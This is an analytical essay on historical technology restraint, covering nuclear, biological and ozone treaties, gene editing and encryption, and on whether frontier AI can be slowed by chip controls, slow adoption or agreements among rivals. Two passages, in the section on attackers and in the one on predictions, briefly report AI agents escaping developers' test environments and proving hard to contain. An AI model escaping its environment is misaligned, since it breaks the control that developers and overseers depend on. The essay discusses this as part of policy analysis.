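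Kennedy's fear that nuclear weapons would spread may have helped to limit their spread. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) describes the belief that civilian reactors would lead to bombs as partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it prompted policies that made secret weapons work easier to detect and sanctions more painful. Predicting that a technology will spread can therefore lead people to stop it from spreading, although believing that its spread is inevitable can lead them to race to build it.

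Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) work much like financial auditors. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they can count, weigh and measure. They also seal containers and leave cameras running, as the IAEA Bulletin (1999) explains. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, before anyone could turn it into a weapon. For highly enriched uranium, the agency sets this at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.

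Inspectors could use this method to establish that a declaration was correct, but not that it was complete. Iraq ran a large secret programme, which inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Some governments had objected to "fishing expeditions" for undeclared material, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1997). In 1997 the agency adopted a stricter model agreement, which gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site and lets them take environmental samples elsewhere. Countries can decline to sign it. Robichaud thinks a careful and patient cheat would probably succeed. Few have managed it. The political scientist Vipin Narang, quoted in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, regards South Africa as the only country to have built a bomb by hiding its programme.

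Enforcing limits by force can make inspection harder. The IAEA planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan in Iran on 13 June 2025, but Israel began bombing Iran that day. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. The agency doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

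The countries that already had the bomb showed much less restraint. By Robichaud's figures, the United States and the Soviet Union had 57,000 warheads between them when the Cold War ended. The world total is now about 12,200, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

The world has avoided nuclear war partly through luck. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) lists 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when miscalculation or error nearly led to the use of nuclear weapons. In 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. If each incident had carried a 5% chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 13 without one would have been 51%. According to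 Martin Hellman, Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and even. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, warns that governments have learned too little from such crises and overestimate their control. Although the nuclear record is good evidence that states can limit who has a dangerous technology, it gives little support to the idea that the owners can handle it safely.

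### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended America's germ weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered such weapons slow and unpredictable, and a country with nuclear weapons hardly needed them. They also worried that a cheap weapon of mass destruction would mostly help America's poorer enemies. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons.

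The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three custodians, and it secretly expanded its own programme almost as soon as it signed. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, many of them for a supposedly civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, deaths that Soviet officials blamed on bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only when a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted the breach in 1992.

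A vaccine factory and a biological weapons factory can use the same fermenters, and a dangerous quantity of germs fits in a small building. Governments spent the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of honest companies.

*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as its best example of a government secretly doing what most people consider unethical. The ban on these weapons still has some effect. No government now admits to having them or argues that it should, and a state that wants them has to hide the work from most of its own scientists.

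### Chemicals that destroy ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in spray cans and refrigerators, rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers replied that this was only a hypothesis. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

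Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 13 years after scientists first proposed that CFCs destroy ozone and before they had proved what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. It required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended nearly all CFC production, by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

Substitutes made it affordable to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986, when it had good prospects of selling more expensive replacements. The Montreal Protocol also discouraged countries from staying out to keep selling CFCs. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members, and later could not sell to them either, so a country that refused to join lost most of its market. A fund set up in 1990 helped poorer members pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations eventually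 joined.

The best-known breach came to light in 2018, when scientists who sample the atmosphere found that emissions of one banned gas had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China without needing permission to inspect factories. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back.

### Two cases of scientific self-restraint

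In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that can live in people. As far as anyone knows, they all did. The following February, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions graded by risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would not attempt the most dangerous ones.

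The American government turned these precautions into rules in 1976 for the laboratories it funded. Researchers broke the rules at least once, in 1977, when a team at the University of California, San Francisco used a DNA carrier that officials had not yet certified. The team then destroyed the results. Officials began to relax the rules in 1979, after years of experiments had caused no known harm, and by the early 1980s most work was exempt. Human insulin from engineered bacteria went on sale in 1982. The pause had lasted only seven months, but it gave biologists time to agree on precautions while little money was at stake.

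Heritable gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo, and so of any descendants. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines had forbidden this since 2003, but carried no clear penalty. A court found that He had forged ethical approval and sentenced him to three years in prison, and in 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and nobody else announced such a birth in the seven years after He's announcement.

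Dozens of countries prohibit using edited embryos to create babies, although no treaty obliges most of them to. But demand is weak, because couples who carry a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. In 2025 American start-ups began raising money to make embryo editing safe. If they succeed, opponents will lose one of their best arguments, which is that the procedure is unsafe.

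### Encryption, a restriction that collapsed

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition and generally let companies export encryption products only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, which was few enough that in 1995 a French student found the right one in eight days using idle computers.

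U.S. export controls on encryption failed because they restricted information. Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case. Supporters published the program as a printed book, which anyone could legally mail abroad to be scanned. Others wore an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Foreign companies sold strong encryption products that American companies could not sell abroad. Courts began to treat computer code as a form of speech, and in 2000 the government abandoned most of the restrictions.

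The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping. The restrictions also did lasting damage to security. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still supported the old export keys and attackers could trick browsers into using them.

### Restraint that nobody remembers

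Famous cases are a poor guide to how often restraint works, because people forget the technologies that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a planned bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee cancelled. England went without mechanised sawmills for centuries because investors wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas later put his list at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed investigation. He argues that historians undercount restraint because they assume an abandoned technology would never have worked.

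The opposite mistake is to count technologies as restrained when hardly anyone wanted them. Maas attributes the decline of America's early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but the batteries of 1910 were heavy and could not take a driver far. Even for nuclear weapons, the rate of restraint depends on which countries one counts. *When Did (and Didn’t) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons. About two thirds of the countries that explored a programme did not acquire weapons, but most of those that launched one did.

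Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, avoids part of this problem by looking for technologies that people have slowed down over safety or ethics even though they seem valuable. American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Many countries have barely pursued human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though the technologies might make those countries more competitive and no explicit agreement stops them. She concludes that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". The history of penicillin supports her conclusion. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

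Grace also argues that nobody has an incentive to build a machine that would destroy its maker. If unaligned superintelligence is such a machine, she thinks refusing to build it is no more of a sacrifice than refusing to eat sand. But self-interest will restrain developers only if they recognise the danger before they build the system, and each may think its own version will be safe.

It matters who would have profited from a restrained technology. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain from a technology but gave it up because of harm to others. One is geoengineering, here meaning putting particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much. Opposition from scientists and campaigners has prevented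 most experiments. But the benefits would go to the whole world, so no company gave up a trillion dollars. The group acknowledges that this is the biggest reason to doubt its examples.

That case also shows how fragile a taboo among scientists can be. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it in 2006, the number of papers on geoengineering grew more than twentyfold within two years.

### What made restraint easier

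Restraint is easier when a technology needs visible inputs, few actors can build it, substitutes exist, armies have little use for it, and outsiders can verify compliance. In the table, each technology scores one point for each condition it meets and half a point for each it partly meets.

| Technology | Visible inputs | Few actors | Substitutes | Low military value | Verifiable | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
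| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes, large factories | Yes, a few dozen producers | Yes | Yes | Yes, from air samples | 5 |
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, enrichment plants and reactors | Partly, about 30 interested states | Partly, allies' protection | No | Partly, declared sites | 2½ |
| Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | No | Partly, a few hundred laboratories | Partly, weakened bacteria | Yes | Partly, through funders | 2½ |
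| Heritable gene editing | No | No, thousands of clinics | Yes, embryo testing | Yes | Partly, after a birth | 2½ |
| Frontier AI | Partly, chips but not copied models | Partly, few leaders and many followers | Partly, weaker or narrower AI | No | Partly, data centres but not their use | 2 |
| Biological weapons | No | No, any state with a drug industry | Yes, other weapons | Partly | No | 1½ |
| Encryption | No | No, any programmer | No | No | No | 0 |

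The scores match the results fairly well, but this is weak evidence because anyone scoring past cases already knows how they ended. Weighting the factors equally is also arbitrary. A visible bottleneck and allies' protection offset the enormous military value of nuclear weapons, while gene editing had no bottleneck but was restrained by weak demand.

Frontier AI falls between nuclear and biological weapons, which suggests that restraint is possible but would be incomplete. The table probably makes AI look easier to restrain than it is, because it leaves out commercial value. CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business, and atomic bombs have no mass market. Maas observes that the technologies people abandoned often required long investment before they produced anything profitable, and that a single institution often controlled the work. AI companies sell each version while they build the next,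 and several of them compete. A government that restricted frontier AI would also be withholding a product that many people already use and pay for, as governments did when they restricted encryption.

### Are chips the enriched uranium of AI?

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear controls worked, at great cost, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. They see no such bottleneck in AI, and their case against nonproliferation (preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a capability) runs as follows:

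1. The main techniques for building AI are public, so rival states can match the best models within months.
2. Some developers publish their models' weights, the adjustable numbers that training produces. Anyone can run these open-weight models, and they are also only months behind the best.
3. Controls on chips can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months at most.
4. A government that wanted a longer delay would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit what researchers may publish.
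5. Even then, one discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the whole system.

They would rather governments invested in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm.

Robichaud replies in effect that AI does have a bottleneck, which is computing power. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and outsiders can locate and observe the clusters of computers it needs. Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Many countries mine uranium, but a single Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. Chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas uranium lasts practically forever, so a country cut off from new chips would fall behind even if it had a large stock.

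Model weights are the main difficulty in restraining AI. A country that has made one bomb from 25 kilograms of enriched uranium needs as much again for the next, but a thief who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fit on a portable drive. But copies still need chips to run. A single server with eight or so high-end chips might be enough to run a model that advises a small group on making a pathogen, but a government that wanted tens of thousands of AI agents to do military research would need a large data centre.

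Chip controls can limit who trains the most advanced models and how many copies anyone can run at once, but they do almost nothing to keep a published model from a terrorist. Kapoor and Narayanan are mainly concerned with such misuse, and they are right that a chip embargo is a poor defence against it. Their argument is weaker against a government that wants to slow the development of the most advanced models. The gap of a few months also reflects policy, because it arose while companies were free to publish their weights. A ban on publishing would probably widen it, though countries outside the ban could still publish.

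Their point about cheaper training is serious. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls to a third each year. A rule that covered only training runs above $100 million would no longer cover it after about two years, and after six years the training would cost about $1.4 million, which a small company could afford. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more harmless projects. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast this with the nuclear system, which they say did not need rebuilding every few years. That understates how much governments changed it. They added export controls after India's test and stronger inspections after Iraq's deception, but those changes came more than 20 years apart, and AI rules might need revising every year.

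As in Iraq, inspectors would find it easier to check what had been declared, by counting the chips in a known data centre, than to find a secret one, although a building that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a fermenter. They would also have to work out what the data centre was being used for. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine, and Robichaud concedes that nobody can easily tell whether computing power is being used for good or bad ends.

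The nuclear precedent is most encouraging for a government that wants to keep the number of frontier developers small. It is much less encouraging for one that wants the leading developers to slow down, since the superpowers kept building weapons for decades while they stopped others from getting them. Most people also count nonproliferation as a success even though nine countries have the bomb, and AI may leave less room for failure. AI Impacts warns that norms and regulations that worked only as well as those on civilian nuclear power would not be enough if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world.

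## Whether slow adoption leaves time to govern AI

Governments that cannot control who builds AI may still be able to govern how people use it, if enough time passes between the invention of a capability and its widespread use. The steering argument's third premise is that AI changes society mainly as people adopt it, and that adoption is slow enough for people to see the effects and respond. The best-known defence of this premise is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who oppose nonproliferation. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, and expect it to transform the economy over several decades.

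### The argument, premise by premise

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Diffusion is the spread of those products into use, which may require firms to reorganise and legislatures to change the law. Narayanan uses programming as an example in a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*. Language models are the invention and AI code editors are the product. Individuals then use the editors to make simple apps, and in the long run software may become extremely personalised.

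The argument runs as follows:

1. A new AI capability changes society only after someone builds a product with it and people change how they work in order to use the product.
2. Habits, organisations and safety rules limit the speed of these later steps, and a better model does not remove the limits.
3. Large economic effects will therefore take decades, even if models improve quickly.
4. Throughout that time, people decide which tasks to give AI and what it may access, and they can monitor it or switch it off.
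5. People can therefore stay in control without drastic limits on AI development.

Much of the essay defends the second premise. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that had seemed accurate in internal tests, but in practice it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because their makers could not safely let them learn by trial and error at that speed.

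People may also have access to a capability long before they use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, sum this up as "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT began offering "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

The fourth premise depends on distinguishing an AI system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing without limit. They think people can stop capable systems from gaining much power, and they find this more promising than trying to give powerful systems the right goals. They propose audits, alarms that call in a human, limits on what a system can access, and automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading when share prices collapse.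 They prefer these to having a person approve every action, because that person would either approve actions without scrutiny or lose business to a less careful rival.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. A person could accept one of these and reject another. Someone might agree that AI is a tool today but expect it to become something else, or doubt the forecast but still prefer rules about uses to limits on models. The prediction also depends partly on the prescription, because many limits on AI's power, they write in their guide, "are (and should be) external to those systems", and people could remove them. Slow adoption gives people time to act, but they may not use it promptly, as the long delay in restricting leaded petrol showed.

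### Programmers as a test case

Programmers adopted AI early and their tools record most of what they do, so their work is a good place to check how quickly new capabilities produce results. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues can review before they accept it. The company put no limit on spending for AI tools, so He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

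Developers who adopted AI first were already more productive than their colleagues, so simply comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated AI's effect. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI. To account for anything that affected the whole company, they subtracted the change in output among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same in those months.

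Output per developer reached 2.09 times its early-2025 level after ten months. The researchers could link part of that increase, a rise to about 1.5 times the earlier level, to developers' own use of AI. The rest came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and they could not determine how much of it was due to AI. Most of the gain linked to AI came with practice. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in collections of code begun since 2022, but in older ones the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Electric motors similarly did little for factories built around steam. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people need time to learn and reorganise, but this company needed only ten months, compared with about 40 years for American factories.

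More code does not necessarily mean more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone.

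| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but the total time people spent on them had not, judging by ratings and downloads in the first three months. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, a large part of the industry.

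They attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and launching products. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that a product needs code, C, and review, R, in equal measure, and that both start at 1. With this elasticity, output is

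(½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the amount of code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%, because reviewers can't keep up. But if AI also doubles the amount of review, output doubles.

The bottleneck therefore lasts only as long as the slow stages need people, and the company that He and colleagues studied was already automating review. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers left a written comment on 21%, down from 39%. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, although that measure can miss defects that take time to appear.

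This case does not fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that a growing share of human work would consist of controlling AI. They expected market forces to bring this about, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be worth using. Here, a successful company used AI to check AI and suffered no obvious harm from reducing human review.

Randomised experiments would be better evidence, but they are becoming hard to run. An experiment in early 2025 found that experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI. When the research group METR (2026) tried to update the result, so many developers declined to work without AI that it considered the new data unreliable. It had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in 2025. The developers' reluctance to give up AI, even for a paid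 experiment, is also evidence that a profession can come to rely on a tool within a few years.

### The American economy in late 2026

Programming is unusual, and AI's effects on the whole economy are still small. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money went on imports. These figures mainly reflect construction, and Furman called the signs of higher productivity from using AI "debatable and not large".

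Economists disagree about those signs. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the optimistic view, which relies on a "J-curve": measured productivity stagnates or dips while firms spend money on reorganising, then rises as they benefit. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, takes the opposite view. Output per hour of work grew by about 2.5% in the year to March 2026, but firms can raise it by buying more equipment or by working their existing staff and machines harder. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that allows for both grew by only 0.07%. One year of such data is weak evidence, and the figures don't cover most of 2026.

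AI has not caused mass unemployment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) puts the American unemployment rate at 4.0% in November, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026) reports that the number of jobs fell by 6,000, when economists had expected a rise of more than 90,000. One economist she quotes thinks the country needs fewer new jobs than it used to because its workforce is ageing and immigration has slowed. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. National totals can also hide losses in particular occupations. For example, employment in insurance had fallen for 13 months in a row, and the totals don't show whether AI was a cause.

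The forecast of gradual change has therefore held for 20 months, which is a weak test of a claim about decades. People who expect sudden change do not necessarily expect economic statistics to show it beforehand. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project forecasters who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will be slow to spread once it exists. One obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is that much of what an organisation knows is not written down. An AI system that could pick up such knowledge on the job, as a new employee does, would be hindered less than today's tools are.

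### Voters, regulators and school districts

If AI spreads through many separate decisions, institutions have many opportunities to intervene. Several American ones did so in the autumn of 2026.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution. The voters influenced where companies could build and which communities would bear the burden, but had no say over what the computers would do. A company that loses in one town can also apply to another. If enough towns refuse, computing power could become scarcer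 and AI could advance more slowly, though voters could not decide that directly on a local ballot.

California's action against the driverless taxi company Waymo was more targeted. Several Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on a freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. On 11 November the state barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). According to Waymo, the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The state could act quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate and can take its cars off the freeways immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that such powers discourage companies from competing by cutting corners, citing Waymo's rival Cruise, which fell behind partly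 because it lost its licence.

The restriction did not affect Waymo's service on city streets, where its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. The restriction may also have made some journeys more dangerous. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, a passenger who switches to a car with a human driver takes a bigger risk.

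In September, New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The districts had little evidence to guide them. In November the same outlet described a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. A moratorium gives researchers time to do better studies before schools depend on AI. But districts can't easily control what students do on their phones at home, so the bans will affect homework less than lessons.

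In all three cases, an institution controlled access to land, roads or classrooms that AI companies or their customers needed, so it could influence where people built or used AI. None of these decisions changed what the next frontier model could do, or affected someone who downloads a model and runs it at home.

### Attackers do not have to wait

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he noted that three and a half years after ChatGPT's debut, economic growth was average, and employment and wages were still rising, even for radiologists. He is much more worried about safety. Kapoor and Narayanan report, in their reply to him for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that he points to cyberattacks and biological threats. Thompson thinks AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it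 develops dangerous abilities that even its makers did not anticipate, and that this could justify preventing companies from selling some products.

Slow diffusion offers little protection against such misuse. A hospital may need years to reorganise around AI, but a criminal can start trying to break into its computers as soon as a suitable model is available. The average user's behaviour matters much less here than it does for the economy. If 100 million people have access to a model and one in ten million wants to commit a serious attack, there are ten potential attackers, even if everyone else uses it harmlessly.

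Serious accidents do not require widespread adoption either. A developer can lose control of an agent during testing, before any customer uses it, as happened in the escapes from OpenAI's test environments that concerned California's attorney general. These escapes are evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, in their 2025 guide, that AI's risks lie in its deployment rather than its development.

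Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They say their view of misuse depends instead on whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that programs that find software flaws on a scale no human could match have been freely available for years. These programs greatly helped defenders, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems than attackers did. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on the steps after someone has the information, for example by screening orders for synthetic biology products and tracking dangerous materials.

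They also acknowledge that the transition may be rough. When malicious software first spread across the internet, attackers had such an advantage for a while that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

The weakness of this reply is that defence depends on adoption. To benefit from an AI tool that finds flaws, a hospital has to run it, understand the results and repair or replace old equipment without interrupting treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of organisational change to be slow. So the delays that protect workers from sudden upheaval also leave defenders exposed for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan say governments need to invest heavily in resilience, and admit that the American government is poorly equipped to do so.

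Their original essay also leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate analysis. This is a large omission because armed forces have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly and can avoid many of the rules that slow hospitals.

### Developers as their own customers

AI companies can adopt AI faster than almost anyone else. Their staff understand the technology, they don't need a regulator's approval to use it on their own code, and they can check much of its work automatically. Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026).

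*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, of which 179 are prominent AI developers. It detected no AI use in pull requests in early 2024, but detected it in 17% by mid-2026. The true share is probably higher, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. Reviewers were also paying less attention to each line. The number of human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early-2024 level for pull requests that used AI, and to 46% for the others.

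Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from slow diffusion is weakest for AI research, because the same company invents the technology, turns it into a product and uses it to build the next model. They reply that even if AI improved itself, it would still face obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation and the need for experiments on people. Those obstacles are a good reason to expect new medicines to take time, but not to expect AI research to be slow. In a footnote to their guide, they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

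### Which predictions have held

The economic predictions in the 2025 essay have held so far. The essay also warned that AI's success on tests would outpace its practical usefulness, which fits the gap between how much code programmers write and how much software they release.

Other predictions have held up less well. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI researchers were "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement. That view is hard to maintain now that AI does a growing share of AI research. Their essay did allow for a gradual increase in automation, which is compatible with the evidence so far, though the increase has been rapid.

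They also expected that agents trained to pursue a single goal would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world, because an agent that followed instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones. But agents have proved both useful and hard to contain, and their developers have continued to release more capable ones.

Mathematics is a more complicated case for Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would far surpass humans in relatively few kinds of intellectual work. In November 2026, as Sunil reported, an Anthropic employee used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a person was using the AI, because they compare AI with people who have AI to help them. By that standard, however, AI could do almost all of the work without ever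 surpassing humans. They also doubt that AI will do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are easier to test, because researchers could run controlled contests.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, because their argument is about what happens after breakthroughs. Evidence against it would have to come mainly from adoption. The study by Demirer and colleagues suggests one test, which is to compare the gain in software releases with the gain in commits. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, a little more than a quarter as much. With all three generations of tools, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%, only a sixth as much. If that fraction rose sharply with the next generation of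 tools, and people used the additional software, that would suggest human bottlenecks were disappearing.

Rapid adoption in important work would be stronger evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no examples of this, even where no regulation prevented it, and that the speed of adoption was a key thing to watch. Their view would be hard to defend if many hospitals let AI choose treatments without a doctor within a year or two of it becoming able to, or if productivity across the economy grew at several times its usual rate for several years. But even without such changes in adoption or productivity, a single attack or escaped agent might do enough damage to disprove their claim that people will stay in control.

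## Whether rivals can agree to slow down

Hospitals and schools may adopt AI slowly, but that does not slow the companies that build frontier models. Those companies could hold back, but each has reason to fear that the others would overtake it. The steering argument's fourth premise is that rival companies and states can agree on limits and check that the others keep them. According to the runaway argument, they cannot. Between September and December 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies publicly supported slower development or common limits, which is some evidence of how rivals behave.

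### "If we stop, someone worse will continue"

Developers who consider AI dangerous often justify building it by pointing to their competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The full argument has three premises:

1. If we stop, a rival can soon build what we would have built.
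2. That rival will carry on whatever we do, and will be less careful than we are or use AI for worse ends.
3. By staying ahead, we reduce the danger by more than our own work adds to it.
4. Therefore we should continue.

The premise about rivals' ability is sound for any single company, since the best models are only months ahead of their competitors. Those competitors include developers in China, which Amodei called "second only to the United States in AI capabilities" in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A leader that stops delays the next advance by roughly the length of its lead. The delay may be somewhat longer, because followers learn from the leader's products which methods are worth trying. But the premise doesn't apply if the leading developers all stop together.

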